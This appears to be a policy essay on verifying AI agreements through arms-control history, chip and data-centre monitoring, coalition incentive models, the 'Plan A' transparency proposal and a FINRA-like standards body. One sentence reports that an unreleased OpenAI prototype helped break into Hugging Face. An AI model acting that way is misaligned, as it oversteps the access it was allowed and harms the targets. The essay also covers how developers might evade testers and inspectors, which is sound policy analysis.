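Coe and Vaynman test the argument on the years between the world wars, when the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could report on it and inspectors weren't needed. Factories could quickly switch from civilian aircraft to bombers, so limits on air forces would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low and it was relying on other countries not to find out.

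Iraq faced a similar problem after the Gulf War of 1991. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections of presidential palaces and of the office that ran Saddam Hussein's personal security. That office had also hidden the weapons programmes. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. The unravelling argument, that silence implies bad news, fails here because Saddam had something other than weapons to hide.

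According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races they examine account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Fear of inspection did not necessarily cause all of that spending, since governments that dislike an agreement for other reasons can cite the risk of spying as an excuse to reject it. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics, but Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home are hard to satisfy mainly because the other side won't accept thorough inspections.

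### The Baruch Plan and Iraq's undeclared buildings

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons would have required countries to reveal a great deal. In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or manage all dangerous nuclear plants and search for secret ones. No country would be able to veto punishment for violations, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bombs first and objected to giving foreign inspectors such wide powers on its territory. A United Nations commission approved the plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

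This failure is consistent with Coe and Vaynman's argument, because inspectors would have located Soviet factories while only the United States had nuclear bombs to drop on them. But the order of steps alone may have been enough to make the plan fail, since Stalin would have had to open up his country and abandon his own bomb project before the Americans gave up anything.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, asks relatively little of countries. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material, and the agency checks that none has gone missing. Measuring uranium in civilian plants reveals few military secrets, and nearly every country has accepted these inspections.

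Iraq accepted these inspections but cheated. Inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha while Iraqi scientists did undeclared work on enriching uranium in other buildings on the site. The inspectors had no routine right to enter those buildings, and the full programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA adopted an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access and lets them take samples to look for traces of undeclared nuclear work, but each country decides whether to sign it.

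Anyone who wants an "IAEA for AI", such as the one proposed in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), therefore has to decide whether its inspectors could inspect more than the data centres that countries declare.

### Covered warheads and managed access

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to inspect each other's missiles without revealing too much about their own. It banned land-based missiles of intermediate range, which were small and mobile enough to escape detection by satellite. American negotiators at first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", until their own government realised that it couldn't let Soviet inspectors into its most sensitive factories. The negotiators later proposed continuous access to only one production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing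 missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both sides understood that some violations might go unnoticed, but they considered these inspections sufficient.

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. They exchanged data on their forces twice a year and could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors picked a missile, and the hosts showed them its front section with covers over the warheads. The inspectors could count the covered objects and check the number against the hosts' declaration, but they could not see how the warheads were built.

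The two countries stopped inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia later refused to resume them. As the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts, Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. The United States then withheld its own data, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The arrangement broke down because Russia no longer wanted it, not because the inspection method had failed, and a different method could not have changed Russia's mind.

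The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has to protect commercial secrets as well as military ones, because inspectors visit working chemical plants. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country. The host can't refuse, but it can limit what inspectors see by covering equipment, turning off computers or letting them enter only a sample of rooms, which they choose. It must then make every reasonable effort to satisfy their concerns in some other way.

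By July 2023, inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared. But no member asked for a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so managed access has been tried against a determined cheat only in exercises. Syria joined in 2013 but gave inspectors an incomplete declaration, and its forces kept using chemical weapons.

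### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its leading scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

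Inspectors would have had trouble telling a weapons programme from ordinary biology. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and that the building around it may be full of unrelated trade secrets. Daley draws on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which studies how technology with both civilian and military uses affects cooperation between states. The technology was only part of the problem, because later negotiations over inspections also ran into disputes about export controls and defences against biological attack.

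Under Coe and Vaynman's inequality, an agreement with almost no monitoring holds only if the parties would gain little by cheating. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, so it lost very little by accepting a ban. Soviet leaders evidently thought these weapons were still worth having.

In Iraq, too, people revealed what satellites and inspectors had missed. Outsiders discovered most of the country's biological weapons programme only after Saddam's son-in-law defected following a family quarrel. Governments can't rely on chance defections, but they can make it safer for people inside a secret project to come forward.

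### Finding the data centres

Large data centres, like battleships, are harder to hide than fermenters. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), inspectors under an agreement limiting AI training would have to track new AI chips, find existing undeclared ones, and make sure that monitored chips did nothing forbidden.

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips, three companies produce the fast memory that goes with them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. If tracking failed, governments could halt production at a handful of factories.

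Many chips are already in use, however. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings for only 15 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. Epoch looked only for large facilities and used public sources, so intelligence agencies can probably do better.

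Smaller data centres look more like ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten measure size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power used | Cooling equipment | Can satellites pick it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual for a building of this size | Usually |
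| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Much less reliably |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | Hardly ever |

In a test, a program that Joshua Clymer wrote to recognise data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts but missed the four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt figure rests on this single analysis. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide a data centre. They think a government could hide a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents and perhaps, with difficulty, one with 100,000.

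Some proposed limits are far below what satellites can detect. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose an agreement that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. The smallest data centre that satellites reliably detect is about 600 times larger than that 16-chip limit. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 1,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in about a month, so someone could break the ban in a building that satellites would probably miss.

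Scher and colleagues would use satellites along with sales records, electricity data, informants and challenge inspections. But verification gets harder over time, because better training methods achieve the same results with fewer chips. Gan (2026) adds in *Agreements Have a Clock* that growth in computing power during a pause would leave other countries less time to respond to cheating.

### Monitoring chips without learning secrets

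Inspectors who have found a data centre still have to find out what its chips are doing. They might want to know how many chips there are, how they are connected, how busy they are and what data passes between them. Daley warns that this information could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, which sites do military work and how a company organises its training. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) makes the same point about monitoring technology in general. AI makes the problem worse because it can combine records that seem harmless on their own.

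Researchers have suggested ways to separate evidence of compliance from everything else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would sit between a group of chips and the outside world and record the traffic in a form both sides could trust. Inspectors could use the record to check the operator's account of what the chips had been doing. The design is still schematic, and it would not help find undeclared chips. Other researchers suggest building monitoring into the chips, or repeating part of a declared training run to see whether the results match.

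Koopmanschap and Barten think close monitoring would be technically sufficient if every chip sat in a monitored building, because inspectors who were still unsure could have the building's power cut off. But they do not consider whether governments would accept this, or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

Daley describes experimental work in which researchers measured and reduced the extra information that checks revealed to inspectors in six narrow verification tasks. Nobody has shown that this would work across a whole agreement, against a government determined to extract as much information as it could. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is therefore much stronger for finding large data centres than for monitoring them without exposing secrets.

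Algorithms are much harder to inspect than chips. A researcher can carry an important idea in their head or write it on a page, and the same idea may be useful for both permitted and forbidden work. To be sure that a laboratory had not improved its training methods, inspectors would need to read its code and notes, which it most wants to keep from rivals. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the monitoring needed could easily be more than the laboratory or its government would tolerate.

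*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 candidate methods for checking limits on research, some aimed at covert projects and others at organisations that have declared their work. It ranks them by an informal judgement of their benefits and drawbacks, so the list is a guide to what researchers might develop. Scher and colleagues, who also want to restrict research, acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information but accept that risk because they think racing to superintelligence is more dangerous. A government that doubts that danger would be unlikely to agree.

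Inspectors could test a model's behaviour directly, and an outside tester could report only whether the model passed, much as the INF sensor revealed only a missile's type. But the tester would still learn a lot from running the model, and the developer might submit a different model from the one it used. Coe and Vaynman suggest that an independent monitor could in principle avoid the conflict between transparency and security if both sides trusted it to report cheating and keep everything else secret. However, a state can exploit a supposedly neutral monitor, as the CIA did with inspection teams in Iraq.

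However good their instruments are, rivals still have to agree on how much certainty is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that neither number came from a technical calculation. The two countries never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required inspectors. An international group of scientists later spent two decades testing ways to detect such explosions, and negotiators used its work in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Daley wants laboratories, chip makers and governments to start similar trials for AI before they negotiate an agreement, and to run them in much shorter cycles because the technology is changing fast.

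## What would make openness the better choice for a coalition?

Better inspection methods help only those rivals that want an agreement. A developer will join a coalition and share its work if it expects to do better as a member than as an outsider, which depends mostly on its competitive position. A coalition can benefit its members and still make the race more dangerous.

### How many members does it take?

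Suppose a coalition would have k members, counting the developer that is deciding whether to join. Each other member's work is worth g to that developer. But outsiders get part of the work without joining, for instance because members' staff change jobs, so only the rest is a reason to join. Leakage, l, is the share that outsiders get. Membership may bring other benefits, worth m, such as extra computing power. By sharing its own work, the developer gives up a lead worth c. Joining pays if

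(k − 1) × g × (1 − l) + m > c.

The table uses invented numbers, with g set at 2 and c at 5, to show how many members the coalition needs before joining is worthwhile.

| Leakage | No other benefits | Other benefits worth 2 | Other benefits worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 1 (everything is public) | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |

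At a leakage of 0.25, each other member's work adds 1.5, so a developer needs at least four partners to justify joining. At 0.75, each adds only 0.5, so the developer needs at least eleven partners, and there may not be twelve frontier developers. If members publish everything, outsiders can read the same research without joining, so membership is justified only if it brings other benefits worth more than 5.

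Leakage gives outsiders less reason to join, but it can be good for safety. If members find a better way to stop models from helping with biological weapons, the world is safer when outsiders copy it.

Nobody wants to be the first member, because a developer on its own gets nothing except m. With no other benefits and a leakage of 0.25, a developer that expects three partners would gain 4.5 and stay out, while one that expects four would gain 6 and join. An empty coalition and a full one are therefore both Nash equilibria. The founders could avoid the empty one by agreeing that nobody has to share until five developers have signed.

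The leader is the hardest to recruit. Suppose six developers might join, and each of the others' work is worth 0.5 to the leader because they are behind. By joining, the leader would give up a lead worth 10 and gain less than 2 from their work, so it would want more than 8 in other benefits. The other five could go ahead without it, since five members are enough for them. If their pooled research then cut the value of the leader's lead to 6 and made each member's work worth 1.5 to it, the leader would join for other benefits of about 0.4. However, the same catching up that persuaded the leader to join would also make the race tighter.

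A member could also join and hide its best work. In the coalition of five with a leakage of 0.25, if the numbers are yearly amounts, an honest member gains 6 a year and gives up 5, for a surplus of 1. A cheat gains 6 and gives up nothing until the others expel it, and then it loses that surplus. If they take a year to catch it, it comes out ahead unless the coalition would have lasted at least five more years. Other benefits worth 2 a year would raise the surplus to 3, and the cheat would then be worse off within two years of being expelled. Generous benefits therefore help to keep members honest as well as to attract them.

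A coalition that shares only safety findings needs fewer members because each one gives up less. If g and c are both 1 and leakage is 0.25, three members are enough.

### Technology in return for restraint

The leader might also join if the laggards offered something more valuable than their research. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a bargain in which a leading state shares technology and a lagging state stops trying to overtake it. Nuclear powers made a similar offer to other countries in the 1960s.

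In the model, two states build up knowledge of AI one discovery at a time. Neither knows which discovery will produce "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race and gives the winner a lasting advantage. Research sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. Under the bargain, the laggard does no research, and the leader gives it one older discovery each time the leader makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the bargain, both race until one of them wins.

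In one of their examples, a state that does research spends 1 per period and has a 40 percent chance of a discovery. A discovery is worth 0.9 per period to the leader if only the leader has it, and 0.45 to each state if both have it. Each new discovery has a 10 percent chance of being the breakthrough, after which the winner gains 1 per period and the other state loses 4. Both states lose an average of 0.25 per period to accidents for each state that does research.

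With these numbers, the bargain holds when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the leader is only one ahead, the laggard has a good enough chance of winning that it would rather race. If the leader is three or more ahead, it has so little to fear from a race that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself. Stafford and Trager call this need for a moderate lead the Goldilocks effect.

The bargain also depends on how bad losing is. When they cut the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the laggard would accept the bargain whatever the gap between the two, but the leader would always refuse it because it no longer feared defeat enough. In the simpler race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, by contrast, teams that minded losing less took more precautions. A policy that makes defeat less painful may therefore make racers more careful but also remove the leader's reason to share.

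The leader could offer money instead of technology, but a laggard that received a single large payment could keep the money and go on racing. Regular payments have a different problem. The leader keeps moving ahead while it pays, and it will stop paying once the laggard is too far behind to be a threat. A laggard that expects this will start racing again shortly before that point, so the leader will stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies to every earlier payment, so the deal never starts. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its word. Stafford and Trager do, however, find cases in which only money works.

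Stafford and Trager also consider what happens when one side can't see what the other is doing. A laggard might do secret research while still collecting the leader's discoveries. In some cases this isn't worth the expense and the risk of an accident that would expose it, particularly if the breakthrough is a long way off. A leader might hide its discoveries. The two states can then agree that the leader will share one discovery every set number of periods, but an unlucky leader may have nothing new to share, and the laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating. The analysis treats each kind of hiding separately, while real rivals would worry about both at once.

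Their historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should stop nuclear weapons technology from spreading, but countries without such weapons objected to a permanent division between themselves and the countries that had them. The superpowers then added articles promising these countries help with peaceful nuclear energy. Some of them could have built a bomb within a decade, so the superpowers had a reason to offer them something.

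Historians disagree about how much the offer mattered, and some studies find that countries that received civilian help became more likely to seek weapons. One of those studies also finds that joining the treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons programme. If an AI bargain worked the same way, the shared technology might help a laggard that later changed its mind about the bargain.

The United States and China fit the model better than the leading American companies, which are so evenly matched that each would probably prefer to race. But nobody knows whether the present gap between the two countries is in the middle range. The laggard also has to accept that the leader will reach the breakthrough first, and in the model it has no control over what the leader does next.

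A first agreement could be modest. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader might hand over all its research up to a certain date. If that date were two years ago, much of the research would already have leaked, so the leader would lose little by sharing it. For the same reason, the laggard would probably offer little restraint in return.

### Letting rivals use the model

A leader can also let a laggard use its technology without explaining how it works. One such proposal, internal model transparency, would require a developer that uses a new model internally to also offer it to researchers at rival companies. The rivals would send it questions and tasks over the internet, and the weights would stay on the owner's servers.

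The purpose of giving rivals equal access is to make automating AI research less profitable. A company with the best coding model can use it to build better models for everything else, and its rivals feel they must do the same or lose. Suppose a company could build such a model for $100 million, earn $70 million by selling access to customers, and gain a research advantage over its rivals worth $50 million. It would come out $20 million ahead. If rivals could use the model for their own research as soon as the company did, the advantage would disappear and the company would lose $30 million, unless the rivals paid enough for access to cover the loss. It might then spend the $100 million on something else.

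The rule changes the incentive less if customers pay more. With sales of $130 million, the company would build the model with or without the rule. Coding models already earn developers a lot of money, so the rule might slow the automation of research only slightly.

This arrangement would hurt the leader in coding and help companies with other strengths. A company with excellent scientific data, for example, could use the leader's coding model to build a better scientific model than the leader's own. A law would have to make the leader take part, because no leader would volunteer. In August 2025, for instance, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude after OpenAI's staff had used Anthropic's coding tool in the weeks before the launch of GPT-5.

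An inspector would have less to check than under an agreement to share all research, mainly whether rivals are getting the same model as the company's own staff. The inspector could give both versions the same tasks and compare the results, and rivals would have a strong incentive to report a weakened version. The regulator would also have to limit prices, because a company could otherwise comply while charging $1 million per question. It would also have to decide how many employees may try a model before rivals must get access. If the number is high, a small team could use the best model to do most of the important research before then. A regulator could fine a company that cheated, but excluding it from its rivals' models would do little to deter a leader whose own model was better.

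Access to internal models would let more people look for dangers. No outsider could have tested OpenAI's unreleased prototype before it helped to break into Hugging Face. But rivals could use the same access to distil the models. Access would also bring lagging companies back into the race, and a slowdown is harder to arrange among more companies.

A cautious first step would be to give access only to outside evaluators and to safety researchers at rival companies, which would avoid most of these problems. This would do little to discourage companies from automating research, because rivals still couldn't use the model to speed up their own work. But it would test whether a regulator can tell which models a company uses internally.

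### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, would go much further. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence by about ten years. The group calls this scenario Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

The two countries would regulate advanced AI jointly and open up all research on it. As Cotra (2026) describes it in *Total research transparency would be nice*, this would roughly let anyone in the world see whatever an AI researcher can see, including training code and designs, and run any experiment a researcher can run. Weights and customers' data would stay secret, and even the researchers would have no direct access to the weights.

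Cotra thinks openness would make safety rules much easier to write. When METR studied four AI companies, it had to show in advance that each question was about risk, so it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss the answers. If the research were open, scientists could find dangers they hadn't thought to ask about. Rules could also be less precise, because experts at competing companies would see violations of the rules' spirit and object immediately.

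In the coalition model, however, total transparency means a leakage of 1. A country that stays outside can read all the research without giving up anything, so countries need another reason to join. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, describes several in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). He argues that China would gain an enforced tie in a race it is losing, and that the Chinese and US governments both fear what uncontrolled AI might do. Other countries would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, use of the AI models and a share of the wealth they create. The United States would get a slower race without letting China overtake it.

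Enforcement would depend mostly on controlling chips. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, find existing ones and move them into licensed data centres that each side's inspectors could visit. Companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba would still train and sell models there, but below a capability ceiling that the two countries would raise together. The AI Futures Project expects to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. It assumes that a government would hide the other 1.5 percent, and calculates that a secret project using them would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

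That estimate of 98.5 percent looks optimistic, since Koopmanschap and Barten's figure for chips that might remain untraced comes to roughly 5 percent of the total. Better training methods would also shorten the ten years, and total transparency would give those methods to a hidden project. Plan A is meant to slow the search for such methods and get most progress from more computing power, but it isn't meant to keep the methods secret.

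One reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted to make spreading advanced research a crime and limit such research to people with security clearance, with Chinese officials present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another replied that both governments would then know about any very efficient method and could each cheat by using it in secret. Publishing the method would still let them do this, and would also give it to everyone else. The case for total transparency is therefore stronger for safety research, and for checking whether companies follow the rules, than for methods that greatly reduce the computing power a dangerous model needs.

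Cotra writes that the plan would mean forcing some of the world's most powerful companies to destroy most of the value of their intellectual property, and that the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Companies whose advantage comes mainly from their data centres would lose less. A government could also pay companies for research they had already done, much as Williams suggested for Celera's genes. But it would be buying from companies that expect to earn enormous sums, and it would have trouble working out a fair price.

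*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique published soon after the plan, objects that the plan says a lot about catching violations and very little about settling disagreements. Under the plan, the United States and China could each disable the other's computing power if willing to lose their own, a threat called mutually assured compute destruction. In the scenario, American regulators want to ban a Chinese company's new training method that Chinese regulators consider safe. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until China agrees to a ban that also binds the United States. The critique asks why either government would put its economy at its main rival's mercy without first agreeing on a procedure for settling such disputes.

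It adds that this threat would be less reliable than nuclear deterrence. Radar can show both sides that missiles are in the air, but the evidence of a dangerous AI project might be a report from experts who disagree with each other. A government might also disable the chips for an unrelated reason, such as hoping to hurt its rival's economy more than its own.

One of the people who wrote the plan replied that even a loose arrangement of this kind would improve on the present race, and invited critics to suggest a better procedure. That is a fair answer to someone who prefers the status quo, but a government has to decide whether to sign. A joint panel might help if its decisions took effect unless both presidents overruled them, though the two countries would have to agree on its members.

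China may also see no need for a deal. The critique estimates the American lead at about eight months and argues that China probably doesn't expect to fall further behind, because it is strong in electricity, batteries and robots. The author replied that if China caught up, the United States would become keener on an agreement, because whoever is losing has more reason to want one. The best time to sign may therefore be when neither country is sure it will win.

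Surveillance is another concern in the critique, because monitored data centres would let a government read almost everything people ask an AI. The plan's author answered that the alternatives are worse for privacy and that Plan A could still work if far more AI use took place without stored records.

The two countries could start much smaller, by exchanging lists of their large data centres or by letting each other's scientists see how companies test for dangerous behaviour. Cotra expects any real arrangement to rely on outside auditors instead of total transparency. She thinks auditors can achieve a lot, but that people would have less reason to trust the resulting AI systems than under total transparency.

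### A standards body that developers pay for

Demis Hassabis proposed a far lighter burden for developers in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July 2026. He asked the United States to set up a standards body for frontier AI, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The industry pays for FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees it.

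Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being sold in the United States, including foreign and open-weight models. Models below the frontier would be exempt. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger became serious enough. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) adds that Hassabis wants independent experts to hold most of the seats on the body's board.

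Members would show their models to the body and not to each other, so they would learn little from one another's work beyond better ways of testing. In the coalition model, this means g is small and m has to provide most of the incentive to join. But c is small too. A developer that is three months ahead would lose a third of its lead if it waited 30 days and its rivals didn't, but hardly any if they all waited.

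Hassabis names two benefits, access to the American market and the prestige of being a frontier developer. A third is predictability. Axios reports that a government order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight in June 2026, and that the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. OpenAI then agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. A leading developer has the most to lose from such a surprise, so a standard test with a known deadline may be worth more to it than to anyone else.

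Foreign developers would gain less from submitting their models for testing. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* points out that access to the American market is the only reason Hassabis gives them to do so. A company that earns nothing in the United States could ignore the tests. Regulators could forbid American cloud companies to run an untested open model, but they could hardly stop people from downloading the weights from a foreign website. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, notes that a government could also build a dangerous model for its own military, with no interest in selling it.

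The body would have to check that a developer releases the same model it submitted, either by keeping a hash of the weights or by repeating some of its tests after release. While testing is voluntary, the body could punish a developer that cheats only by telling the public. Once testing is compulsory, it could keep the model off the market. Dario Amodei wants compulsory testing immediately. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts Hassabis's plan with Amodei's call for a federal agency that could block releases from the agency's first day. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepts a voluntary start for practical reasons, but Kahn quotes him as saying "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules. Bengio also wants independent audits of whether companies meet the standards.

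FINRA's record gives some reason for doubt. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA labelled no firms high-risk in the first year after it gained the power to do so, although the consultancy SLCG counted at least 13 that deserved the label. A body that depended on three or four AI companies for most of its income would have even more reason to avoid offending one of them. Compulsory fees, set in advance, would make it harder for a company to threaten to withhold the money.

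Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was considering such a regulator. Officials circulated a draft order, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. 李佳 (Li Jia, 2026), writing for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, relays a report that Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang had publicly opposed new rules, and that the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first.

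OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create an AI standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Its planned name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

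SAFA's planned work is fairly modest. Li lists support for outside testing before release, common rules for reporting accidents, and a system for approving auditors. The companies had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. Members would give up little of their lead by doing this work, so a coalition of three could be worthwhile for them. But an AI company could refuse to join SAFA, or leave after a bad result, and go on selling its models, whereas firms that sell shares to the American public generally have to belong to FINRA.

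### What members could get in return

A government could strengthen any of these coalitions by adding benefits that only members receive. Different benefits suit different developers, and some are easier than others to withdraw from a member that cheats.

| Benefit | Who would value it most | Could the coalition withdraw it? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Smaller developers and outside safety researchers | Yes, at once | Members could use it to race faster |
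| Market access | Developers with large sales in that market | Yes, if a government enforces the ban | It has no hold on military projects |
| Government contracts | Developers that sell to the state | Yes, though the state may depend on the product | Officials could use contracts to reward political friends |
| Liability protection | Large developers that expect lawsuits | Yes, for future accidents | Members may take less care, and victims may go uncompensated |
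| Shared safety research | Developers with small safety teams | Only future findings | Outsiders may need it more than members do |

Offering computing power is a poor way to recruit a leader, because it already has more than its rivals. The offer would work better for a laggard that has to give something up. A government could restrict donated chips to safety tests, and inspectors could check this fairly easily if the chips stayed in a public data centre.

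Market access and liability protection are more useful for recruiting leading developers, because both are worth more to a bigger company. A developer with $20 billion of American sales has a hundred times as much to lose from exclusion as one with $200 million. Liability protection would be safer if it covered only accidents that a member reported promptly and took agreed precautions to prevent. A member that hid an accident would then face the full cost of a lawsuit, so the protection would reward openness directly. Hassabis offers neither liability protection nor government contracts in his essay, so Congress could add either to make his proposal more attractive.

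Benefits that depend on a government also give that government power over the coalition. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) argues for independent standards and audits instead of a regulator that the White House controls. If officials could exclude a developer because they disliked its politics, members would be less willing to hand over embarrassing evidence. Published conditions and a right to appeal in court would reduce that risk.

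### When the coalition becomes a cartel

The benefits that attract members can also harm everyone else. Suppose companies had to join the coalition to sell AI in the United States, and the founders set a testing fee of $50 million. A company with $20 billion in sales could easily pay the fee, but a new company with $40 million in sales could not, so the founders would have shut out a competitor without making any model safer.

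Critics already suspect SAFA of something similar. Li reports that Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be among the first companies SAFA assessed, though it might cover them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that these developers would then have to meet standards they had no part in writing. Since the three founders sell closed models, they could choose tests that an open model would inevitably fail, such as a requirement that developers be able to withdraw a model after release.

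Such a requirement might also be right, because nobody can recall published weights. A rule that disadvantages open models could protect the public as well as the founders' profits. Outsiders can judge the rule better if the coalition publishes the danger it has in mind and the evidence for it. Hassabis's plan for an independent majority on the board would help, and he also wants seats for representatives of open-source developers. Fees proportional to sales would keep small companies from paying more than they can afford.

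A coalition that pools research on capabilities is harder to defend. Its members would all advance faster, and if they kept their findings from outsiders, new companies could not match their joint lead. Publishing the findings would help every laggard and covert project. Safety findings raise fewer of these problems. Members could use them first and publish them after, say, six months, or as soon as a fix was available if early release would help attackers. Members would get a short advantage as a reward for sharing, and outsiders would get the safeguards without needing the founders to admit them.
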